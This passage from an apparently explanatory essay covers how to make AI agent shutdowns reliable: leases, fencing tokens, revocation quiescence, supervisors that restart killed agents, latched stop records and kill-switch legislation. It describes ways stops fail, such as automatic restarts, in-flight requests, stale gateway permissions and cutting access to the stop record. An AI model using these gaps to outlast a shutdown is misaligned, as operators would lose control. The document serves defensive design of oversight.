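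A request that the gate has already approved can still take effect after the operator cancels the run. Suppose the gate releases a payment, and the tool's process freezes for ten seconds before sending it. If the operator cancels the run during the freeze, the payment still goes out when the process resumes. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall what it has released. To stop such a request, the service that receives it has to check whether the permission is still valid.

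### Leases and fencing tokens

Distributed storage systems have the same problem with locks. In *How to do distributed locking*, Kleppmann (2016) recommends giving every lock a time limit, which turns it into a lease. But a lease can expire while its worker is paused, and the worker can then resume without detecting this.

A fencing token is a number that lets the storage reject a stopped worker's late writes once a newer worker has written. Each new lease comes with a higher token, the worker attaches the token to its writes, and the storage rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has received.

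| Time | Event | Highest number seen by the storage |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Worker A gets the lease, with number 7 | 6 |
| 10:00:05 | A reads the ledger, prepares a change and freezes | 6 |
| 10:00:30 | A's lease expires | 6 |
| 10:00:31 | Worker B gets the lease, with number 8 | 6 |
| 10:00:33 | B writes to the ledger with number 8 | 8 |
| 10:00:50 | A wakes and tries to write with number 7 | 8 (A's write rejected) |

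Without the numbers, A would overwrite B's change. A can't prevent this by checking the time before it writes, because it may freeze between the check and the write. The write can also be late for reasons outside the process. Kleppmann cites a GitHub incident in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

In this example, the storage first receives number 8 with B's first write. If A had woken at 10:00:32, the storage would have accepted A's change even though A's lease had expired. When an operator stops an agent, there may be no successor to send a higher number, so the operator's software has to send it to the storage directly. From then on, the storage rejects any request from the old agent, whether that agent is dead, frozen or still running.

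### How long until nothing more can happen

Many outside services don't check fencing tokens, but an operator can still limit how long an agent stays active by making it check before each request that its lease is still valid. To stop the agent, the operator stops renewing the lease and waits for it to expire.

Let R be the time left on the lease when renewal stops. If the agent's clock is slow by up to E compared with the clock that set the expiry time, the agent may think its lease is valid until R + E. It can send a request at the very end of that period, and the request can take up to D to take effect. The longest time to quiet is therefore

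T = R + E + D.

In the worst case, the agent renewed the lease just before the stop, so R is its full length. With a 60-second lease, a clock error of 2 seconds and requests that stay in flight for at most 90 seconds, the operator has to wait 152 seconds.

The formula holds only if the agent doesn't freeze between checking its lease and sending the request. A freeze lengthens the wait by its own duration, which can't be known in advance. A hard kill removes this uncertainty because the dead process can't send anything new. Its own requests have all settled after D, which is 90 seconds in this example. The full formula still applies to any other agents the process launched that hold their own leases. D is the hardest part to establish because, as Li noted, few services publish a limit. If a service checks the lease's expiry time when a request arrives, network delays no longer matter, but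 the service may still take time to act on a request it has accepted.

Shorter leases reduce the wait but increase the number of renewals. The table is calculated for 1,000 agents that each renew halfway through the lease, with the same clock error and in-flight time as before.

| Lease | Longest time to quiet | Renewals per second | Renewal outage that agents can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 692 seconds | About 3 | About 5 minutes |
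| 1 minute | 152 seconds | About 33 | About 30 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 102 seconds | 200 | About 5 seconds |

Shortening the lease from ten minutes to one saves nine minutes, but shortening it from one minute to ten seconds saves only 50 seconds, and most of the remaining wait is for requests in flight. The shorter lease also makes the agents more fragile. According to the documentation for etcd, a storage system that provides leases, a pause in a program can make a lease expire by mistake. A healthy agent that freezes for six seconds could lose a ten-second lease but would keep a one-minute lease.

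If people have to approve renewals, short leases also make them less attentive. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many requests for renewed permission lead people to grant broad, lasting approvals, which defeats the purpose of short leases.

Another option is to check a central kill switch before every action. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that does this, so a stop takes effect at the agent's next action instead of when its credentials expire. The check doesn't remove the wait for requests already in flight, and it must be fast because every action has to wait for it.

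### When withdrawing permission doesn't reach everyone

Large systems often keep copies of an agent's permissions at several gateways, the programs that let its tool calls through. Withdrawing the permission at the centre isn't enough if a gateway still has an old copy. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (a different Liu from the RetryBench author), divide a withdrawal into six stages:

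1. The issuer records it.
2. The issuer's software queues a notice.
3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver stores it durably.
5. Every gateway starts enforcing it.
6. No further effects occur during a set period of observation.

The test system had two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers stored and acknowledged the notice, but a network fault kept one of them from passing it on. Its four gateways let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and on a second set of machines. About half the calls got through because the test sent that share to the affected gateways, so the proportion doesn't estimate how often such faults occur. The test does show that an agent can still be changing files after the notice has been stored and acknowledged.

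In another test, an agent powered by GPT-4.1 mini chose its own actions as it went along. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the withdrawal reached only the receiver's storage, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 effects.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes rechecking an agent's authority at the moment a request takes effect. This can catch an old permission that is still in circulation, but only where the receiving system allows the check.

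### Quiescence

An operator who withdraws an agent's authority wants to know when the agent can no longer cause anything. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, define this condition as root-scoped authorization quiescence. The authorization root is the original grant from which an agent and its helpers get their permissions. Quiescence requires that every service on a declared list has stopped accepting protected effects that depend on the withdrawn grant, and that every relevant effect a service accepted before it started refusing them is accounted for.

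A system can be quiescent while some processes are still running. If a booking agent works for both the sales and research departments and sales withdraws its grant, the agent may continue with research's bookings. If a booking has valid support from both departments, the agent can continue with it only after formally switching it to research's grant. *VERA* (2026) addresses the related problem of withdrawing one link in a chain of delegation without cutting off agents that are still authorised by another route. Quiescence also doesn't undo earlier actions, so a payment that the bank accepted before the stop remains paid.

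Zhu and Wang's procedure starts with a cut, a durable record that retires the grant and prevents anyone from issuing new permissions under it. Each service then sets up a fence, after which it rejects requests that rely on the retired grant. Finally, the services account for messages in transit between them. Without this step, two services could both appear finished while a message was still in transit, because one might correctly report that it has nothing to send just before it sends the message, and the other might report that it has received nothing just before the message arrives.

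The procedure returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. "Not quiescent" means the procedure found something still active, such as an undelivered message. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and a missing answer never counts as a success, however long the procedure waits.

Zhu and Wang tested 17 cases in a local simulation. In the two cases with only a cancellation, the worker acknowledged the cancellation, but its late effect still went through. The late effect also went through in the one case with only a cut, because the worker had already scheduled it. In the two cases with both a cut and a fence, the service rejected the late effect. It did so again after a restart and when a process tried to use outdated information. The simulation used no real outside services, so it tests the procedure's logic, not how well companies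 could carry it out.

Heartbeats offer a simpler way to extend a stop to delegated agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes a scheme in which a helper's authority lapses when its parent stops sending proof that the parent is still running. Killing the parent therefore limits how long the helpers can act, provided the clocks and keys work as expected. The scheme doesn't handle requests that the helpers have already sent.

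A full certificate of quiescence requires every service on the list to cooperate. If a mail provider offers no fence, no expiry and no reliable way to check what it has accepted, the verdict stays indeterminate however long the operator waits. The operator can still kill the agent and block its network access, but may have to warn the recipient that an unwanted email could arrive.

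## Automatic restart against a shutdown that lasts

Suppose an operator has killed the invoice agent, and every request it sent has settled. A second later, a supervisor starts a new copy of the agent. A supervisor is a program that watches other programs and restarts them when they stop.

A supervisor that restarts a process after an operator kills it is working as intended. In a crash-only system every stop is a crash, and the supervisor's job is to restart whatever has crashed. When a Linux machine runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process with SIGKILL, just as an operator might. The supervisor can't tell the two cases apart from the result, and the killed process can't report which one occurred. The operator's intention therefore has to be recorded outside the process, where the supervisor checks before it restarts anything.

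### What supervisors do after a kill

The Erlang programming language gives every supervised process one of three restart types. The supervisor always restarts a permanent process and never restarts a temporary one. It restarts a transient process only after an abnormal end, which includes a forced kill. An operator who kills a permanent or transient process will therefore see it restart.

To keep the process stopped, the operator has to instruct the supervisor to terminate it. But the supervisor stores that instruction only in its own memory. If the supervisor crashes, its replacement starts every process on the original list, including the one the operator stopped.

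Erlang supervisors also have a restart limit. By default, if a supervisor would have to restart processes more than once within five seconds, it ends its remaining processes and then itself. The supervisor above it may then start the whole group again.

On most Linux systems, systemd supervises the services. With the setting `Restart=on-failure`, it restarts a service killed by SIGKILL but not one ended by SIGTERM, which it counts as a clean exit. With `Restart=always`, it restarts the service in both cases. `systemctl stop` prevents a restart under every setting, because systemd then ends the service itself and records that someone requested the stop.

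Even then, the service can start again at the next boot, or earlier if a timer or another service triggers it. An administrator can prevent this with `systemctl mask`, which blocks every start, including manual ones, until somebody removes the mask. Removing the mask doesn't start the service.

systemd has a restart limit too, by default five starts in ten seconds. A service that crashes immediately reaches the limit in about a second. A service that fails every three seconds never reaches it and can go on restarting for months, so the limit is no protection against an agent that does something harmful once a minute.

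Kubernetes, which runs programs on large groups of machines, works from a desired state. An operator might declare that three copies of an agent should be running, each in a unit called a pod. Kubernetes keeps comparing this number with the actual one, and if somebody deletes a pod, it creates another. To stop the agent, the operator has to set the desired number to zero. Some companies keep the desired number in a file and use a tool such as Argo CD to enforce it. If the number in the file is still three and the tool's self-healing option is on, the tool will undo the operator's change, and the agents will return.

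Durable execution systems restart tasks instead of processes. If an operator kills a Temporal worker, the interrupted step times out and Temporal gives it to another worker, which rebuilds the run from its history. To stop the run, the operator has to terminate the workflow. Temporal then records the termination in the history, and no worker continues that run, though a schedule can still start a new one.

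A standby machine can keep a service running even after an operator has correctly stopped it on the active machine. Under VRRP, a protocol for backup routers, the active router sends a message every second by default, and a backup takes over if it receives none for three to four seconds. A router that shuts down gracefully sends a final message saying that it is leaving, so the backup takes over in less than a second. Because this kind of failover replaces the active machine whether it crashed or was stopped deliberately, an operator who wants to end the service has to stop the standby too, preferably first.

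### Emergency stops on machines

Factory engineers have had to solve this problem for machines that can injure people. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, the stop stays in force until somebody deliberately resets it by hand. The reset must not restart the machine; it only allows a separate command to do so. If someone releases the stop button while a colleague still has a hand in the press, the release therefore doesn't start the press.

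This is a latched stop. Unlike an ordinary off switch, it separates deciding that the reason for the stop has gone from deciding that the machine should now run.

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, says that a machine must not start by itself when power returns after a failure if that could be dangerous. This case is very close to that of a supervisor restarting a process. The standard also defines three categories of stop, which have rough counterparts in software.

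| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart in software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controls cut power to the moving parts at once | A hard kill |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the controls cut the power | A graceful shutdown with a deadline, followed by a hard kill |
| 2 | The machine stops, and the power stays on | Pausing a process that stays in memory |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. The designer chooses between them after assessing the risks, because cutting the power at once can itself be dangerous. A heavy grinding wheel with an electric brake keeps spinning if the brake loses power, and a crane's electromagnet drops its load.

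Most agents that only handle data have no such load to drop. An agent that controls a building's cooling might, because a hard kill leaves every valve where it was. A category 1 stop would give the agent a few seconds to put the valves in a safe position. Something outside the agent must enforce the deadline, as systemd does when it sends SIGTERM and then, after 90 seconds by default, SIGKILL. But this still relies on an agent that may be malfunctioning to choose the safe position. It seems better to give the cooling system its own simple thermostat that takes over when the agent stops communicating, so that the operator can use a hard kill.

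### A stop record for software

The software equivalent of the latched button is a stop record, a durable entry showing that a job must not run. It has to exist before the kill:

1. The operator writes the record, with the name of the job, the time, the reason and the operator's own name, and waits until it is durable.
2. The operator kills the process.
3. Before starting the job, any supervisor reads the record. If a stop is in force, it leaves the job down.
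4. A person with the authority to do so clears the record. Nothing starts.
5. Somebody gives a separate command to start the job.

If the operator killed the process first, the supervisor could restart it before the operator typed the next command. By default, systemd waits only a tenth of a second before a restart.

A narrower race remains in step 3. A supervisor might read the record, find no stop, and start the job just after the operator has written the stop and killed the old process. To prevent this, the supervisor uses a conditional write to register each new start in the same store as the stop record. The write succeeds only if the record hasn't changed since the supervisor read it. If the operator's stop came first, the registration fails and the supervisor doesn't start the job. If the registration came first, the operator finds the new process on the list and kills it too.

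The supervisor has to read the record before recovery begins, because recovering software may immediately resend a pending payment with its saved key. The record also has to identify the job rather than the process, since a restarted process gets a new process ID and a standby runs on a different machine.

The stop record should be stored outside every snapshot that anyone might restore with the job. For example, an operator might stop the agent at 10:10, with the stop recorded in the agent's own database. If an engineer later repairs the database from a 10:00 backup, the stop record is lost and the agent starts. Kubernetes has the same weakness, because restoring a backup of its store also restores the desired number of replicas from the time of the backup.

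Somebody may also restore the stop store itself from a backup. One protection is to number every change and keep the latest number in a second place. If the restored store's latest change is 11 but the second place has 12, supervisors treat the record as unreadable until a person has checked it.

The agent and its helpers must not be able to edit the record. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote, recommends isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and the same rule makes sense for this record.

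The company has to decide in advance who may clear a stop. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should control the switch when AI is embedded in business software. In American factories, each worker doing maintenance puts a personal padlock on the machine's power switch, and normally only that worker may remove it. A company can't copy this rule exactly, because the operator who stopped an agent may be on holiday when the stop needs clearing, but it can name a deputy to clear it.

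Stopping an agent should be easier than clearing the stop, as it is with the red stop button on a factory machine. But a person has to stand next to the machine to press the button, whereas a stop record can be written over a network, so an attacker with write access could stop all of a company's agents. A reasonable compromise is to let many people stop a single agent and only a few stop all of them.

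Security vendors have begun to sell tools that help keep an agent shut down. CrowdStrike's new tool terminates an AI agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its access to the company network, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. A plain `kill -9` doesn't block a relaunch. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than finding out in time which one to stop and proving afterwards what it did.

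### When the supervisor can't read the record

Suppose the invoice agent crashes while a network fault separates its machine from the stop store. The supervisor receives the same information whether or not an operator has written a stop in the meantime. Any rule that restarts the agent in one case therefore restarts it in the other, as in Li's proof about lost requests.

| Rule when the record is unreadable | If nobody has stopped the agent | If an operator has stopped it |
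|---|---|---|
| Stay down | A healthy agent is unavailable until the link returns | The stop holds |
| Restart anyway | The agent is back at once | The stop fails |

Which rule is better depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let p be the chance that an operator has stopped the agent, A the cost of leaving a healthy agent down, and H the harm from restarting a stopped one. Restarting has the lower expected cost only if (1 − p) × A is greater than p × H, which means that

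p < A / (A + H).

If an hour without the invoice agent costs 50 dollars in late fees and a resumed fraud would cost 100,000 dollars, the supervisor should restart the agent only if the chance of a deliberate stop is below about 1 in 2,000. For a telephone exchange, an outage could easily do far more harm than a mistaken restart, and then the supervisor should restart it unless a deliberate stop is nearly certain.

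Outages and deliberate stops can be correlated, so their rarity alone doesn't justify a very small p. An agent that floods the network can cause the outage and be the reason for the stop, and an intruder who wants to keep an agent running has a motive to cut the link. If supervisors restart agents whenever the record is unreadable, anyone who can block access to the record can cancel a stop.

By default, when a machine loses contact with the Kubernetes control plane, the Kubernetes agent on that machine keeps its pods running and restarts those that crash. If an operator sets the desired number of copies to zero during the fault, the copies on all other machines stop, but any copy on the disconnected machine keeps running until the connection returns or somebody switches the machine off.

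The stricter rule reduces availability more when software reads the record more often. A store that works 99.9 percent of the time is unreachable for almost nine hours a year. If agents have to read it before every action, none of them can act during those hours. If supervisors read it only before starting an agent, the supervisor of an agent that crashes once a day will fail to reach the store about once in three years. But an agent that is already running then won't detect a stop, so checking only before a start works only if the operator can also kill running agents.

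A company can ease the choice by letting supervisors rely on their last successful reading for a limited time, in effect a lease. With a limit of five minutes, outages shorter than that cause no disruption, but a new stop may take up to five minutes longer to reach a machine that is cut off. Keeping copies of the record on several machines makes outages rarer. Even with both measures, the company still faces the choice for a machine that stays cut off for an hour.

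### The case for each side

People who run large services have good reason to want automatic restarts. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly almost eight times a day, and people rarely had to step in. If every stop had set a latch that a person took 20 minutes to clear, the GPUs would have been idle for nearly six more days. People clearing eight latches a day would also soon quit checking why the run had stopped.

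A lasting shutdown can itself cause harm. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that suddenly losing access to a model could disrupt the work that depends on it overnight. He adds that triggering a kill switch too readily, or without clear standards, could cause economic harm even though the switch is meant for safety. The article advises companies to list the processes that rely on each model and prepare a fallback.

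However, the operator often stops the agent before anybody understands the problem. Restarting it then runs it again under the same conditions, perhaps at night when nobody is watching. A mistaken restart can also do more harm than a mistaken stop, which usually only delays work, because the restarted agent can send messages and payments that nobody can recall.

False alarms are tolerable only when recovery is quick, but a latched stop keeps an agent down after a false alarm until a person has looked into it. Operators may therefore become reluctant to kill agents.

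Giving the operator two commands would resolve much of the disagreement. One kills the process without writing a record, so the supervisor restarts it. This suits a hung program or a leak. The other writes a stop record before killing the process, so the supervisor doesn't restart it. This suits an agent that is doing something nobody wants. No stop record is written when a process fails by accident, so the latch doesn't slow recovery, and the Llama 3 run would have restarted as quickly as before.

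Automatic monitors are harder to classify, because a monitor that detects a suspicious payment can't distinguish between a bug, an attack and an unusual but honest supplier. It should probably write the record and call a person if it monitors an agent that handles money, but probably not if it monitors a public website. A restart limit is a crude version of the same idea, since it stops restarts after repeated accidents, but in systemd the stop doesn't survive a reboot.

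### What laws and official guidance ask for

Lawmakers and security agencies have mostly focused on making sure a company can stop its AI at all. Many companies apparently can't yet. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, reported by ITPro, 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A category 1 stop fits the "safe state" wording at least as well as a hard kill does. The article doesn't address restarting or who may clear a stop. Article 15 says providers can make these systems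 robust through redundancy, including backup plans. A system could therefore seem to follow both articles even if an automatic standby takes over after someone presses the stop button.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes the advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. The NCSC adds that ending the process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to restrict network access quickly and cut the link between the agent and the model it runs on.

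Neither account includes advice on restarting, but those extra cuts would help with it. If a supervisor restarts an agent that has no link to its model, the new copy can't choose any actions. It could still resend saved requests if the network were open, which is a reason to cut both the model link and the network. The cuts protect only while they stay in place, so somebody has to make sure that no automatic repair undoes them.

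One list in the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners contains recommendations that can conflict. It recommends fail-safe settings under which an agent stops and refers uncertain cases to a person. The next two items recommend failover management, to reduce the effect of system failures, and partial operation when some functions fail. All three are sensible, but the list doesn't specify which takes priority when the apparent failure is an operator's stop.

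On 18 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to work with experts on recommendations for changing state law. The order doesn't yet require any company to build a kill switch. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists the subjects to be covered, including a kill switch for frontier models and ongoing verification by an independent organisation that it works. Restarting isn't on the list, though a verifier who checked the system an hour after a test shutdown would discover an unwanted restart. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the governor wanted the recommendations by 16 November and had vetoed a bill with a kill-switch requirement in 2024. He left the definition of a kill switch open, saying it "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk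 to", as The Tribune's *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework* reports.

The most detailed text is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such a system. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the system down.

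The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after certain incidents, including at least ten deaths from conduct that nobody intended, or interference with a lawful instruction to shut down. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would then verify this, for example by inspection. Disobeying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

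The bill makes the legal order hard to overturn. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails and the order stands.

The bill doesn't require a technical safeguard to keep a model from restarting after a shutdown, and it sets no procedure for lifting an order once the danger has passed. A company could truthfully confirm a shutdown at noon and have a supervisor process reverse it a minute later. The restart might breach the order, and a court might treat it as interference with the shutdown, but the bill leaves both points to interpretation. The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring companies to move dependent work to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. That would protect hospitals and power grids from a sudden loss of service, but it would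 also bring the fault back if the earlier version had the same one.

The bill instructs the Secretary to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days of the bill becoming law. These standards could easily fill the gap by providing for a stop record and specifying who may clear it.

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Congress had not passed it by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted a vote in the lame duck session, the weeks before the newly elected Congress meets in January. If Congress does not pass the bill by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), mandatory kill switches have support in both parties, but divided government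 will probably leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.
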